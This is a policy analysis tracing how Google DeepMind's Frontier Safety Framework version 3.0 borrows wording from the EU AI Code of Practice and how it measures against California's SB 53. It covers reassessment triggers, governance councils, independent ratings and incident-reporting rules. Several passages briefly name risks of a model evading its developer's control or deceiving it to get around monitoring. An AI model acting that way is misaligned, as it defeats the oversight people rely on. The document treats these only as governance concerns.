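The word "acceptable" is too common to show that Google took it from the Code. Anthropic was using it two years earlier, in September 2023. The first version of its policy set out the safeguards it would need to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. METR describes the purpose of all such policies in similar terms. Outside AI, the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001 requires organisations to set "risk acceptance criteria", so Google's security staff would have known the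 phrase whether or not they had read the Code.

Flynn and colleagues present "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" as part of a more detailed account of Google's risk assessment. They attribute the revision as a whole to experience and evolving best practice.

But ordinary practice does not explain the timing very well. Anthropic's policy had been public for almost seventeen months when Google published version 2.0, which did not use the word "acceptable". Seven and a half months later, after signing a Code that has a commitment on deciding whether risk is acceptable, Google used the word throughout the September 2025 version. Google's research is not a strong explanation either, because how much risk to accept is more a question for managers than for scientists.

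The phrase "acceptance determination" is better evidence than the single word. Google uses it for one step of its new assessment process, and the Code's Commitment 4 is titled "Systemic risk acceptance determination". Risk management standards more often call this step "risk evaluation". Google could also have found the phrase in METR's template, which has a section called "Risk acceptance determination", but METR based the template mainly on the Code.

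xAI's policy changed in a similar way. The passages of its draft that METR quoted in March 2025 referred to "thresholds" that its Grok models would have to meet. By August, a month after the Code appeared, xAI was calling such limits "risk acceptance criteria". One of them was that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A model could pass this narrow test and still be dangerous, but an outsider with the questions could check the result. Google adopted the same term without publishing any comparable number.

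The Code is therefore the most likely source of the new heading and its terms, although the Code's drafters and Google both drew on an older vocabulary of risk management. The Code explains the conditions under the heading much less well. Google could have written most of them by describing its existing practice of comparing models with thresholds, reviewing safety cases and recommending security levels. The main addition was the comparison with competitors' safeguards, which Google could have included without the Code.

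## Wording shared with the EU Code on assessment and updating

Version 3.0 shares the EU Code's vocabulary of risk acceptance. Google also added passages on when to assess a model, what evidence to use and how often to update the framework, and some of them follow the Code almost word for word. These close matches are the best textual evidence that Google consulted the Code when drafting version 3.0.

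Set side by side, the texts read as follows, with the Code's measures in brackets.

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the risks | "powerful capabilities" | "high-impact capabilities" | "high-impact capabilities" (AI Act, Article 3(64)) |
| When to review the framework | "periodically" | "at least once a year" | "every 12 months" (1.3) |
| Reason for an earlier review | No equivalent | "adequacy" or "adherence" has been "materially undermined" | "adequacy" or "adherence" has been or will be "materially undermined" (1.3) |
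| What the review covers | "implementation of the Framework" | "management of systemic risk", and adherence | Whether measures are "appropriate for the systemic risks", and adherence (1.3) |
| Reason to reassess a model | "exceptional increase in capabilities" | "justification for why the risks stemming from the model are acceptable" no longer holds | "justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable" no longer holds (7.6) |
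| Work that need not be repeated | No equivalent | Where an earlier assessment is "still appropriate" | Parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate" (1.2) |
| How safeguards might fail | No equivalent | "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" | "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" (4.1) |
| Evidence from outside the model | "risk landscape analysis" | "model independent information" | "model-independent information" (3.1) |
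| Evidence after release | "post-mitigation testing" | "post-market monitoring" | "post-market monitoring" (3.5) |
| Outside advice | "external parties" | "external actors, including governments" | "external actors, including governments" (1.1) |

Google also changed its general name for such policies from "Frontier AI Safety Frameworks" to "Frontier AI Safety and Security Frameworks". The Code's term for such a document is "Safety and Security Framework".

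Most of the phrases shared with the EU Code are in text that Google wrote or rewrote for version 3.0. The older wording remains in passages that Google kept from version 2.0, such as a sentence about reviewing the framework "periodically" and another about "powerful capabilities".

### Reassessing a changed model

Measure 1.2 of the Code sets out two levels of testing, with lighter tests during development and a full assessment before release. A signatory can, for example, run the lighter tests at the end of a development stage or after a certain amount of training computation. These tests continue after release, alongside monitoring and the study of serious incidents, and the results can trigger another full assessment.

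In version 3.0, Google DeepMind describes a procedure that matches the Code's in substance, although the two descriptions share few words. It runs general tests, including automated benchmarks, at points such as the end of a training run, and uses the results to decide whether a risk assessment is necessary. It also assesses every new frontier model for its first external deployment. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind had said only that it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any that might be exceptionally more capable than their predecessors.

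The wording is much closer on what triggers a new assessment. Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its report to the AI Office if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. Measure 1.2 then requires another full assessment. Google repeats the Code's full description of that justification, except for the word "systemic", and also refers to the justification being "materially undermined".

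In the Code, however, the clause is the test for when to reassess, and a change in the model's capabilities is only one example of a reason to do so. Google's test is whether a new version has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", and it uses the Code's clause to explain why such a change matters.

If Google trained a released Gemini model further and its score on a set of coding exercises rose from 60 to 75 percent, both texts would probably call for a new assessment. Google might instead leave the model unchanged but connect it to a web browser and a payment service. The Code gives "access to additional tools" as an example of a change that can undermine the justification. Under the framework, the need for a new assessment would depend on whether Google counts what the model can now do as a new capability.

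Under the Code, Google might have reason to reassess Gemini even if the model itself had not changed. This could happen if criminals used a competitor's similar model in a serious attack, or if a new testing method showed the old results to be unreliable. Google's test covers neither case, although Google does say it may revise a safety case after monitoring a released model.

The Code is also stricter about timing. A signatory that deliberately changes a model must finish the reassessment before putting the changed version on the market. Google sets no such deadline for later versions, except that a model that has reached a misuse or AI research CCL needs a safety case review before external deployment.

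Google's promise to reassess a model ends when it retires the model or deploys a more capable one. Measure 7.6 of the Code has a similar exception, but only for a separate duty to send the AI Office an updated report on the company's most capable models at least every six months. A signatory can skip that update if, for example, it will release a more capable model within a month. The duty to reassess when the justification fails has no such exception. If businesses kept using an older Gemini model after its successor came out, Google might still have to reassess it under the Code, but Google has not promised to do so in the framework.

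The two texts agree more closely on reusing earlier assessments. In the coding example, Google could rerun its cyber tests and keep its earlier findings on manipulation if they were "still appropriate". The Code allows the same, but only for earlier assessments of the same model, while Google refers to "a previous risk assessment" without specifying the model. To rely on an assessment of another model, a signatory to the Code must meet the separate conditions for a safe reference model.

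### Updating the framework itself

The framework's clause on updates is its closest match to the Code. Measure 1.3 of the Code requires a signatory to assess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has undermined, or will undermine, the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it. Google's clause uses the same standard of belief and the same terms, "adequacy", "adherence" and "undermine". Google also divides the assessment into the same two parts: whether the framework is suitable for managing systemic risk and whether the company has followed it.

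Google uses the term "systemic risk" here without defining "systemic", though everywhere else in version 3.0 it writes about "severe" risks. In the passage on reassessing models, it repeated the Code's clause but left out "systemic". Most likely, Google adapted the Code's sentences to its own vocabulary and either overlooked this instance or kept it on purpose. An AI Office official checking for compliance with Measure 1.3 would recognise the clause at once.

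This clause also has nearly the same effect in both texts. Taken literally, Google's wording commits it to more than the Code requires, because Google says it will update the framework every year, whereas a signatory must assess its framework every year and update it "as appropriate". This may be loose drafting, since Google then says that after the assessment it "may" update its risk domains, CCLs, tests and safeguards.

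Google promises less than the Code requires in other respects. Under the Code, a company that expects its framework to become inadequate in three months must act before it does. Signatories must also record any failures to follow the framework since the last assessment, with the reasons, and plan remedies if more failures are likely. Each update must include a changelog explaining how and why the framework has changed. Google promises to assess its adherence but does not commit to these details, and version 3.0 lists the dates of earlier versions but not the reasons for the revisions.

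The yearly deadline probably changed little in practice, since Google had published each new version within nine months of the last. It mainly turns a habit into a commitment. Outsiders can check whether a new version appears on time, but not whether Google has honestly assessed its own adherence.

### Margins for error and sources of evidence

The three verbs about failing safeguards come from the European Commission's text on safety margins, in Measure 4.1. Google lists them among the factors for a safety case, directly after later improvements to the model, which the Code's margin must also cover. Google's phrase for these, "capability improvements after the risk assessment", differs from the Code's by only a few words. Google leaves the possibility of a mistaken assessment out of this list, though it allows for some error elsewhere by setting alert thresholds below the CCLs.

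Despite the shared wording, Google again commits to less than the Code requires. Under the Code, signatories must apply a safety margin to each systemic risk they identify, even for a model that is far from dangerous. Google considers these factors only for a model that has reached a CCL and needs a safety case. For the misuse CCLs, Google writes only that the assessment "could take into account" such factors. It omits "could" for the AI research CCLs, which makes that commitment slightly firmer.

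The Code uses "model-independent information" to mean evidence about a risk that does not come from testing the model in question. Measure 3.1 lists examples such as literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts and interviews with experts. To assess the risk of cyber attacks, a signatory might study recent ransomware cases and ask network defenders which tasks still hold attackers back, then use the answers to help decide what to test. Google mentions such information once, as something it reviews "as appropriate", and does not explain the term, which readers unfamiliar with the Code would struggle to understand.

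The gap is wider for post-market monitoring. Signatories must gather information about how a released model behaves and whether its risks are still acceptable. They must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version of the model and to a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. Google names post-market monitoring as a source of evidence and a possible reason to revise a safety case, but the framework doesn't mention free access for evaluators.

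The reference to governments also looks like a partial answer to one of the Code's requirements. Measure 1.1 requires a framework to describe whether outsiders such as governments influence decisions to go ahead with a model and, if so, by what process. Google writes that it "may engage" such outsiders to inform its development and deployment practices. It does not say whether they influence particular decisions, and it describes no process.

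The AI Act uses the term "high-impact capabilities" to decide which models carry systemic risk. In the framework, the term is only a general description, because the CCLs determine what Google has to do. Google's procedures would be the same if it had kept the earlier wording, "powerful capabilities".

### Other places where Google could have found the words

A shared phrase is good evidence of borrowing only if Google is unlikely to have found it elsewhere. By that standard, shared wording about regular review is not good evidence. In its March 2025 survey, METR counted twelve companies with published policies, and it lists updating those policies over time among their common elements. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) quotes Anthropic's commitment to revisit and re-approve its safeguards at least annually. That commitment covers safeguards, not a whole policy,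 but yearly review is such an ordinary idea that Google did not need the Code to think of it.

"High-impact capabilities" and "post-market monitoring" are less common in company policies, but both were in use well before the final Code. The first had been in the AI Act since 2024. It was also part of the debate over the Code by the spring of 2025, when the Center for Democracy & Technology objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the draft limited risk assessment to dangers arising from such capabilities. The group argued that this excluded risks to fundamental rights. "Post-market monitoring" comes from product regulation, while AI developers more often write about what happens after "deployment". Version 3.0 of Google's framework mentions post-market monitoring under the heading "Post-deployment processes". Google's use of "high-impact capabilities"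 and "post-market monitoring" suggests the influence of European law, but it doesn't show that Google took the terms from the Code.

"Model-independent information" is a more specialised term. It appears in Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which the independent experts drafting the Code released on 11 March. The AI company Hugging Face welcomed the draft's greater attention to such information in its comments, *EU AI Act*. Google could have picked up the term from this draft five weeks after publishing version 2.0 of its framework, and four months before the final Code.

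METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* could have been an intermediate source, since Google cites METR's work in version 3.0. The framework's earlier edition follows the third draft of the Code, and the later edition (2025), last updated on 13 August, follows the final text. The August edition has a section on "model-independent information", so Google could have found the term there. But METR took the term from the Code, so the Code would still be the original source.

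The sample is a much less likely source for the three verbs. The Code warns of safeguards being "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted", but the August edition refers to the "probability of their circumvention", so that passage could not have supplied the other two verbs. METR also rewords the conditions for reassessing a model to refer to material changes in its capabilities or in the assumptions behind the decision to accept its risks.

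The word "circumvented" is common. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), published ten days before the Code, warns that safeguards which remove dangerous knowledge from a model "can be circumvented" if someone puts the knowledge back. Google had also written in version 2.0 of its Framework about models that could "circumvent basic oversight mechanisms". The distinctive part is that the September 2025 Framework and the Code use the same three verbs in the same order, next to the same point about later improvements.

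METR's earlier edition already has a review every 12 months, or sooner after changes "that could undermine Framework adequacy", so the main idea of the update clause probably dates from the March draft. That edition also lists sources for the review, including industry practice and relevant research. Google's list is loosely similar, with "relevant high-quality research" and information from industry forums, whereas the final Measure 1.3 has no such list. This faintly suggests that Google's staff had worked with the earlier draft as well as the final Code, but they may equally have thought of such obvious sources themselves.

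For a changed model, METR's earlier edition calls for a new report after a "material change in the systemic risk landscape" that undermines the original assessment. The final Code, like Google's framework, refers instead to the justification for accepting the risks. If METR followed the March draft closely, Google must have taken its wording from a later text. But METR may have paraphrased, as it did elsewhere.

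Some of these phrases are much stronger evidence than others that Google drew on the Code. Yearly review is common practice, and "high-impact capabilities" and "post-market monitoring" suggest only European law in general. "Model-independent information" suggests the Code or something based on it. The best evidence is the update clause, the clause about the justification for accepting a model's risks, and the three verbs with the point beside them. "Still appropriate" and "external actors, including governments" would mean little by themselves, but Google uses them for the same subjects as the Code. A drafter could have written any one of these phrases by chance, but it is much less likely that all of them appeared by chance in one document ten weeks after the Code was published.

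### Whether the words could have come from Google

The shared wording could also have come from Google, whose representatives might have suggested a phrase that the Code's drafters then adopted. The Code's safety chapter was drafted over several rounds with feedback from providers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, and Google was among the companies that commented. Oliver and colleagues received 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second, and held workshops for providers. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) reports that around 1,000 stakeholders took part in the working groups and provider workshops.

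None of these phrases appear in version 2.0 of the framework, from February 2025, which is evidence against the Code's drafters having taken them from Google's established vocabulary. Google could still have proposed them as new wording during the last round of feedback on the Code, between March and July. In that case Google would have written them first, but the people who revised its framework would still have been using language from negotiations over a legal code, so the revision would still have had legal input.

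The legal wording of the update clause also makes it more likely that Google adapted the clause from the Code than the reverse. A Google researcher might well have suggested ways in which a safeguard can fail, but terms such as "adherence" and "reasonable grounds to believe" are more typical of a lawyer, and the Code uses the second for several of its duties.

### What copied wording can and cannot explain

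Copied wording is much better evidence of how someone drafted a passage than of why the company decided to cover a particular risk, because different people may have made that decision months earlier.

Version 3.0 could have the same wording, including the phrases borrowed from the Code, whether or not the Code prompted Google to add a manipulation CCL. In one imagined history, Google's researchers decide to add the CCL in the spring of 2025 because their experiments are nearly ready, and in August lawyers revise the procedures to satisfy the Code. In another, the researchers have no plans to add it until the lawyers tell them that signatories must assess manipulation.

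These histories are even harder to tell apart because the shared phrases are in passages about assessment, safety cases and updates, most of which apply to several kinds of risk. A clause about reviewing the framework every year would be just as useful without the manipulation CCL. The CCLs themselves contain few distinctive phrases from the Code, and the manipulation CCL follows the Code's definition only loosely. This is consistent with lawyers or policy staff revising the procedures while researchers wrote the thresholds, though Google has not described how it divided the work.

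Internal records could settle whether research or the law led Google DeepMind to add the manipulation CCL, but the published text can't. A memo from before the first draft of the Code that proposed the CCL for the framework's next version would suggest that research was the cause. A compliance review from July 2025 that listed manipulation as a missing risk would suggest that the law was.

The evidence of legal influence is stronger for the procedures themselves, because the Code's rule and the wording Google copied cover the same action. The Code requires signatories to review their frameworks at fixed intervals and for stated reasons. Google replaced a vague promise of periodic review with one that closely follows that requirement. Its research on manipulation or misalignment does not explain this change as well.

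Similar language does not always mean a similar obligation. Where the Code says that signatories "will" gather information or allow for a margin of error, Google often writes "as appropriate", "may" or "could". Using the Code's terms makes the framework easier for the AI Office to compare with the rules, and the softer wording leaves Google more freedom, both of which a company preparing for supervision would have reason to want.

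Counting shared phrases can also miss legal influence, since Google could have adopted a procedure or added a risk because of the Code and then described it entirely in its own words. Google's two levels of testing resemble Measure 1.2 more closely in practice than its brief mention of post-market monitoring resembles Measure 3.5, but only the mention of post-market monitoring uses the Code's term for the activity.

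## What the EU Code asked for and version 3.0 left out

Version 3.0 shares clauses with the Code, so whoever drafted it probably had the Code at hand. Measure 1.1, which lists what a signatory's framework must contain, would then have been an obvious place to start. Most items on the list are descriptions of what the company does, so Google could have covered much of it in a few extra pages, but it left several items out of the public text.

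| What the framework should contain | What version 3.0 has | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger points for lighter evaluations, with a justification | An example, the end of a training run | Partial |
| Risk acceptance criteria, with a justification | Criteria for misuse and AI research, none for misalignment | Partial |
| Safeguards needed at each risk tier | A security level and examples of other safeguards for each misuse and AI research CCL | Present for those CCLs |
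| Estimates of when models will reach higher tiers | Nothing | Absent |
| Whether and how outside input affects decisions | Google "may engage" outsiders | Partial |
| Who is responsible for assessing and reducing risk | An unnamed "governance function" approves safety cases | Partial |
| How the company updates the framework | A yearly assessment, which unnamed governance bodies review | Present |
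| A changelog with reasons (Measure 1.3) | Dates of earlier versions | Absent |

A stricter reader could find more gaps, because Measure 1.1 also calls for a high-level description of everything a signatory does to follow the safety chapter. The template in METR (2025) distinguishes between contents that come from the numbered list and those that come from this broader requirement.

### Triggers, forecasts and reasons

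Google writes that the end of a training run "may" trigger its general tests, but doesn't say whether every run counts or how much a model may change between tests. A developer could instead promise to test each time the computing power it has used quadruples, and explain why it considers that interval safe. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that version 1.0 had a set testing schedule, which Google later replaced with a promise of regular evaluations. The gap therefore predates version 3.0, which narrowed it slightly.

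The lack of forecasts in version 3.0 is a clearer omission. For each risk with tiers, the EU Code requires the company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the company must state its assumptions and uncertainties. In an invented example, Google might estimate a 50 percent chance that a Gemini model reaches the cyber CCL by the end of 2026 and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2027, assuming that training compute keeps growing at its recent pace.

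Google must already make short-range forecasts of this kind, because its alert thresholds have to flag when a model might reach a CCL before the next assessment. Longer forecasts would let the AI Office judge whether safeguards will be ready in time. Such forecasts matter most for automating AI research, where Google recommends RAND's security level 4. That level may involve isolating the model's weights and strengthening data centres, which would take any company more than a few weeks.

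Google could have met the Code's requirement on outside input by stating that outsiders have no say in its decisions. The wording in version 3.0, "may engage", leaves it unclear whether a government's objection to a release would reach the people deciding on it. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind thanked seven outside organisations by name, including METR and Apollo Research, but they had commented on the framework, not on the release of a particular model.

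Version 3.0 has no changelog, so readers have to compare it with earlier versions or rely on the blog post by Flynn and colleagues, which explains only the larger additions. Version 2.0 came closer to having one, even though the Code was not yet final. Google explained in that version's footnotes why it had dropped the autonomy domain and changed the process for deployment safeguards, and it later logged the repair of a broken link. It did not record that version 3.0 deleted the sentence about putting development on hold.

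### The councils that Google stopped naming

Version 2.0 had a short section on governance that named three internal bodies: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. Version 3.0 omits the section and does not name any of these bodies.

| Task | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a response plan after an alert | Bodies "such as" the three councils | Nobody specified |
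| Approving a safety case | "Appropriate corporate governance body" | "Appropriate governance function" |
| Checking that Google follows the framework | AGI Safety Council, periodically | Google assesses this, and "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the assessment |
| Reviewing a new version of the framework | Nobody specified | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" |

Google also removed an approval step. Under version 2.0, if a model passed an alert threshold without reaching the CCL, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did, a governance body had to review and approve the response plan. Under version 3.0, Google would still draw up a plan, but nobody would have to approve it. The safety case review applies only to models that have reached a CCL, so it would not cover these plans.

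The Code's Measure 8.1 divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles, and Measure 1.1 requires the framework to describe who holds responsibility. To satisfy Measure 8.1, a company could have a board committee or an independent council oversee the whole process. Executives who run research or products, such as the head of research, would be responsible for managing the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, would monitor how they manage those risks and must not also run research or products. Someone like the head of internal audit would tell the board or council whether the system is adequate.

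Separating these roles is meant to ensure that the people who want to launch a model are not the only ones judging whether it is safe. Readers cannot tell from the phrase "appropriate governance function" whether Google separates them. The Code does not explicitly require a framework to name committees, but naming them would have been an easy way to start. The AGI Safety Council was a candidate for the oversight role, since it was already reviewing how Google implemented the framework and the Code accepts "councils or boards" if they are suitably independent.

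Version 2.0 was also unclear. With "such as" and "and/or", Google left open which council approved what, and it did not explain who sat on the councils or whether they could overrule an executive. But naming them gave outsiders something to ask about. The names still mattered in November 2025, two months after version 3.0 came out. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's table comparing companies' frameworks with the Code, used version 2.0 for Google's entries on decision-making, advice and oversight, and labelled them accordingly. The institute also found no mention in the framework of internal reporting channels or protection from retaliation, which the Code gives as signs of a healthy risk culture.

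Google has not explained the removal. The councils may have changed, or responsibility may have moved from the laboratory to its parent company. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that the April 2026 text refers to "Google" where earlier versions had "Google DeepMind", which would fit such a move. But in that case Google could have published the new names.

The Code may have given Google a reason to be vague. If the framework assigned a decision to the AGI Safety Council and another committee made it during a hurried launch, Google would have to record a failure under Measure 1.3. Referring only to the "appropriate" body makes such a failure unlikely, because Google alone decides which body is appropriate. This is a guess about motive, but it would explain why Google published less about its governance under new legal duties than it had when its commitments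 were voluntary. Even in the governance section it added in April 2026, Google does not say who can block a deployment.

### The condition on other developers

The framework moved closer to the Code when Google deleted its warning that it might not adopt the protocols unless other developers adopted similar ones. Stelling and colleagues list this warning among the changes since version 1.0 that lowered Google's score, so Google had added it only in February 2025.

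In version 3.0, Google DeepMind still writes that some safeguards protect society only if "all relevant organisations" provide similar protection, and that its security recommendations are otherwise "of limited social utility". But it no longer warns that it might therefore not follow the framework.

Google made several smaller edits to the same introductory passage. In version 2.0, released in February, it called the protocols its "recommended approach", some safeguards "recommendations for the industry collectively", and the whole framework "exploratory". It removed all three descriptions from the introduction to version 3.0, which reads less like advice to the industry and more like a description of what Google itself does.

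The Code is a good explanation for these edits. Its signatories commit to implementing the measures in their frameworks, and a company cannot easily do that with a document it calls a set of recommendations. Google may also have dropped "exploratory" because it had grown more confident after using the framework for a year and a half, but that explains less well why it removed the condition on competitors.

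### What Google may keep confidential

The AI Office gets an unredacted framework, which may fill some of the gaps in the public one. Measure 10.2 requires a public version only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and allows it to be a summary. The company can remove material from the public version to keep its safeguards effective or to protect sensitive commercial information.

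These grounds would justify some of the gaps better than others. A forecast of when Gemini will reach the cyber CCL would reveal some of Google's plans to competitors, and exact trigger points might reveal how it trains its models. It is harder to see what Google would protect by withholding council names it had already published, or its reasons for changing a public document. But a summary can also omit details for brevity, so leaving these out of version 3.0 does not breach the Code.

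The AI Office has other ways to find out who makes decisions. In a report on each model, signatories must tell the office how they decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision. The office can also ask for records of key decisions about risk. Google could therefore have told the regulator everything that Measure 1.1 requires while telling the public much less.

It is not known whether Google submitted a longer framework than the one it published. Google does not describe version 3.0 as a summary of a longer text. The review of version 3.1 says that Google, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, does not appear to have introduced a separate compliance framework. That makes it somewhat more likely that the public framework is close to the one Google submitted, but a reviewer would not be able to see a confidential annex.

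### How independent assessors rated version 3.0

Neither of two independent assessments of version 3.0 measures its compliance with the Code. In the more detailed one, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They note that the criteria resemble some of the Code's provisions, but they did not map the criteria to the Code.

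Scores for each criterion range from 0 percent, if the framework does not mention the subject, to 100 percent, if its treatment is exemplary. Vague promises such as "we may consider" score lower than firm ones. Two researchers divided the initial scoring between them, and two others checked it for consistency. They looked only at the published frameworks, not at model reports or research papers.

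| Part of risk management | Google DeepMind | Median of twelve companies | Highest company score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 22% | 16% | 32% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 21% | 17% | 28% |
| Treating risks | 27% | 21% | 41% |
| Governance | 12% | 20% | 49% |
| Overall | 20% | 18% | 34% |

Google came fifth overall and scored above the median in everything except governance, where only Magic and Cohere, two smaller developers, scored lower. The low scores across the industry partly reflect a demanding standard, since a company that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion would still score only 54 percent. Google's weakness in governance is more informative because the other companies were judged by the same standard.

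Stelling and colleagues also compared versions 2.0 and 3.0 and listed five changes that lowered Google's scores: the removal of the councils, vaguer CCLs, less detail about monitoring, a weaker promise to update safety cases, and the use of competitors' models to justify a release. But the study's summary of each company's strengths still lists Google's large number of governance bodies as a strength and names all three, apparently because nobody updated that passage after version 3.0 came out.

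The researchers gave Google 50 percent for monitoring risks outside its own models, the highest mark any company received on that criterion, partly because Google refers to "model independent information", a term it shares with the Code. Because the score is based on published text, a company can gain marks for using the right term even if, as here, the commitment behind it is slight.

The Future of Life Institute relies on expert judgement instead. For its *AI Safety Index* (2025), a panel of AI researchers and governance specialists reviewed eight companies. Google DeepMind stayed in the top three with Anthropic and OpenAI, though Anthropic scored highest in every domain. The same three companies led the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), but by then Google had published version 3.1. The overall ranking also covers subjects such as current harms and information sharing, so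 it is little help in assessing particular measures of the Code. The institute's comparison tables are more useful because they show where Google's text and the Code differ.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with strong internal practices but a sparse document would score low under their method. They argue that a low score still matters because they chose practices they believe companies should document publicly. Their results are therefore better evidence of how far outsiders can hold Google to account than of how safely it works.

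### Whether the gaps count against a compliance motive

If Google had written the public framework mainly to comply with the Code, it would probably have covered the list in Measure 1.1 first. Describing who is responsible for risk takes far less work than building a new evaluation, and Google had already written part of that description. Google deleted that text, which is hard to reconcile with using the Code as a checklist for the public document.

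The gaps are much weaker evidence about Google's overall motives. Outsiders could check forecasts, names of decision-makers and reasons for changes, and later hold them against the company. A company that wanted to satisfy the AI Office while revealing little to anyone else would put this information in the confidential version and keep the public text general. Its public framework would look much like version 3.0, with procedures that follow the Code's wording and few details about who carries them out.

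## California's requirements and the April 2026 revision

California's SB 53 also lists what a developer's safety framework must describe. The EU Code lets signatories share much of that description only with the AI Office, but SB 53 requires large developers to publish it. They may redact trade secrets and security details if they explain what kind of information they removed and why. A developer could therefore satisfy the Code by putting details missing from its public text in a confidential annex, but this would not satisfy SB 53.

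SB 53 took effect between versions 3.0 and 3.1. If Google wrote version 3.0 with the bill in mind, version 3.1 should have needed few additions to satisfy the law.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The duty to publish a framework applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, with their affiliates, earn over $500 million a year. The framework must deal with "catastrophic risk". According to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

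- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Google's thresholds in version 3.0 cover similar risks, but Google did not fit them to this definition. The framework gives no number of deaths or dollars for "severe" harm, although the bill had included the billion-dollar figure since early July and the 50-person figure since mid-July. Version 3.1 gives no number either.

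The two texts also differ on cyber attacks. Suppose a criminal gang uses Gemini to find flaws in hospital computers and write code to exploit them, with people directing every step. Google designed its cyber CCL for this kind of help, but SB 53's definition probably excludes it because people supervise the attack. In July, the bill still covered a model's ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The Assembly narrowed that wording by September, but Google's threshold covered assistance, as it had in version 2.0.

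SB 53 and Google's framework are closer on what to compare a model with. SB 53 excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". In version 3.0, Google measures additional harm against a world without generative AI. Both therefore disregard help that a search engine already provides, but not help that another company's chatbot provides. Google uses this baseline only to judge whether a model has reached a CCL. Its acceptance criteria still let it count comparable public models in favour of a release. The similar baselines may have a common source. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection traces the bill's approach to the governor's working group, which in June 2025 recommended focusing on risks beyond those of earlier technologies such as search engines.

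### The ten items a framework must describe

The law requires developers to describe how they approach ten subjects. The table shows what version 3.0 has on each, how that compares with version 2.0, and whether the subject was already in the bill by mid-July 2025.

| Subject | Version 3.0 | Change from version 2.0 | In the bill by mid-July |
|---|---|---|---|
| National and international standards, and best practice | Links to official guidance and other companies' policies | Little | No |
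| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | CCLs | Already present | Yes |
| Safeguards based on the assessments | Security levels and deployment safeguards | Already present | Yes |
| Review before deployment or extensive internal use | Safety case reviews, including for some large internal deployments | Extended | No |
| Assessment by third parties | External evaluations "as appropriate" | Little | Yes |
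| Updating the framework, and recognising substantially modified models | Yearly updates, and a test for changed models | Mostly new | Partly |
| Protecting unreleased weights from modification or transfer, by insiders or outsiders | Security levels aimed at theft | Little | Yes |
| Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | No procedure | Little | Yes |
| Internal governance | Unnamed governance bodies | Weaker | No |
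| Risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight | Safety cases for AI research CCLs, optional monitoring | Stronger in part | Yes |

Google could have satisfied several of these items with very little text, because SB 53 requires developers to describe their approach but sets no standard for it. Version 3.0 covers thresholds and safeguards most fully, but both were already in version 2.0. The main additions that match SB 53 are the reviews of internal deployments and the rules for updates and changed models.

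Incident reporting is the clearest gap. Under SB 53, critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, and death or injury resulting from unauthorised access to a model's weights, or from their theft or alteration. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers must report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

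Version 3.0 comes closest to incident reporting where Google says it aims to inform authorities about a model that has reached a CCL and poses an unmitigated risk. That statement depends on a model's abilities rather than on whether an incident has happened. If someone stole a model below every CCL and used it to injure people, California's law would probably require a report, but Google's statement would not apply.

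### How the bill changed while Google was revising the framework

MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reported that the Senate passed an earlier version of SB 53 in May 2025. The Assembly later added the duty to publish a safety document. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* (2025) lists Assembly amendments on 8 July, 17 July, 2 September and 5 September. A detailed list of what the document had to contain was therefore public by 8 July, two days before the Commission published the EU Code.

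This early list was in some ways more demanding than the final law. It required developers to describe their procedures "in specific detail". At a hearing on 16 July, the bill's author agreed to add capability thresholds and, from 2030, independent audits. By September, the Assembly had removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. It had also made developers' assessments of internal use confidential, with summaries going only to the state.

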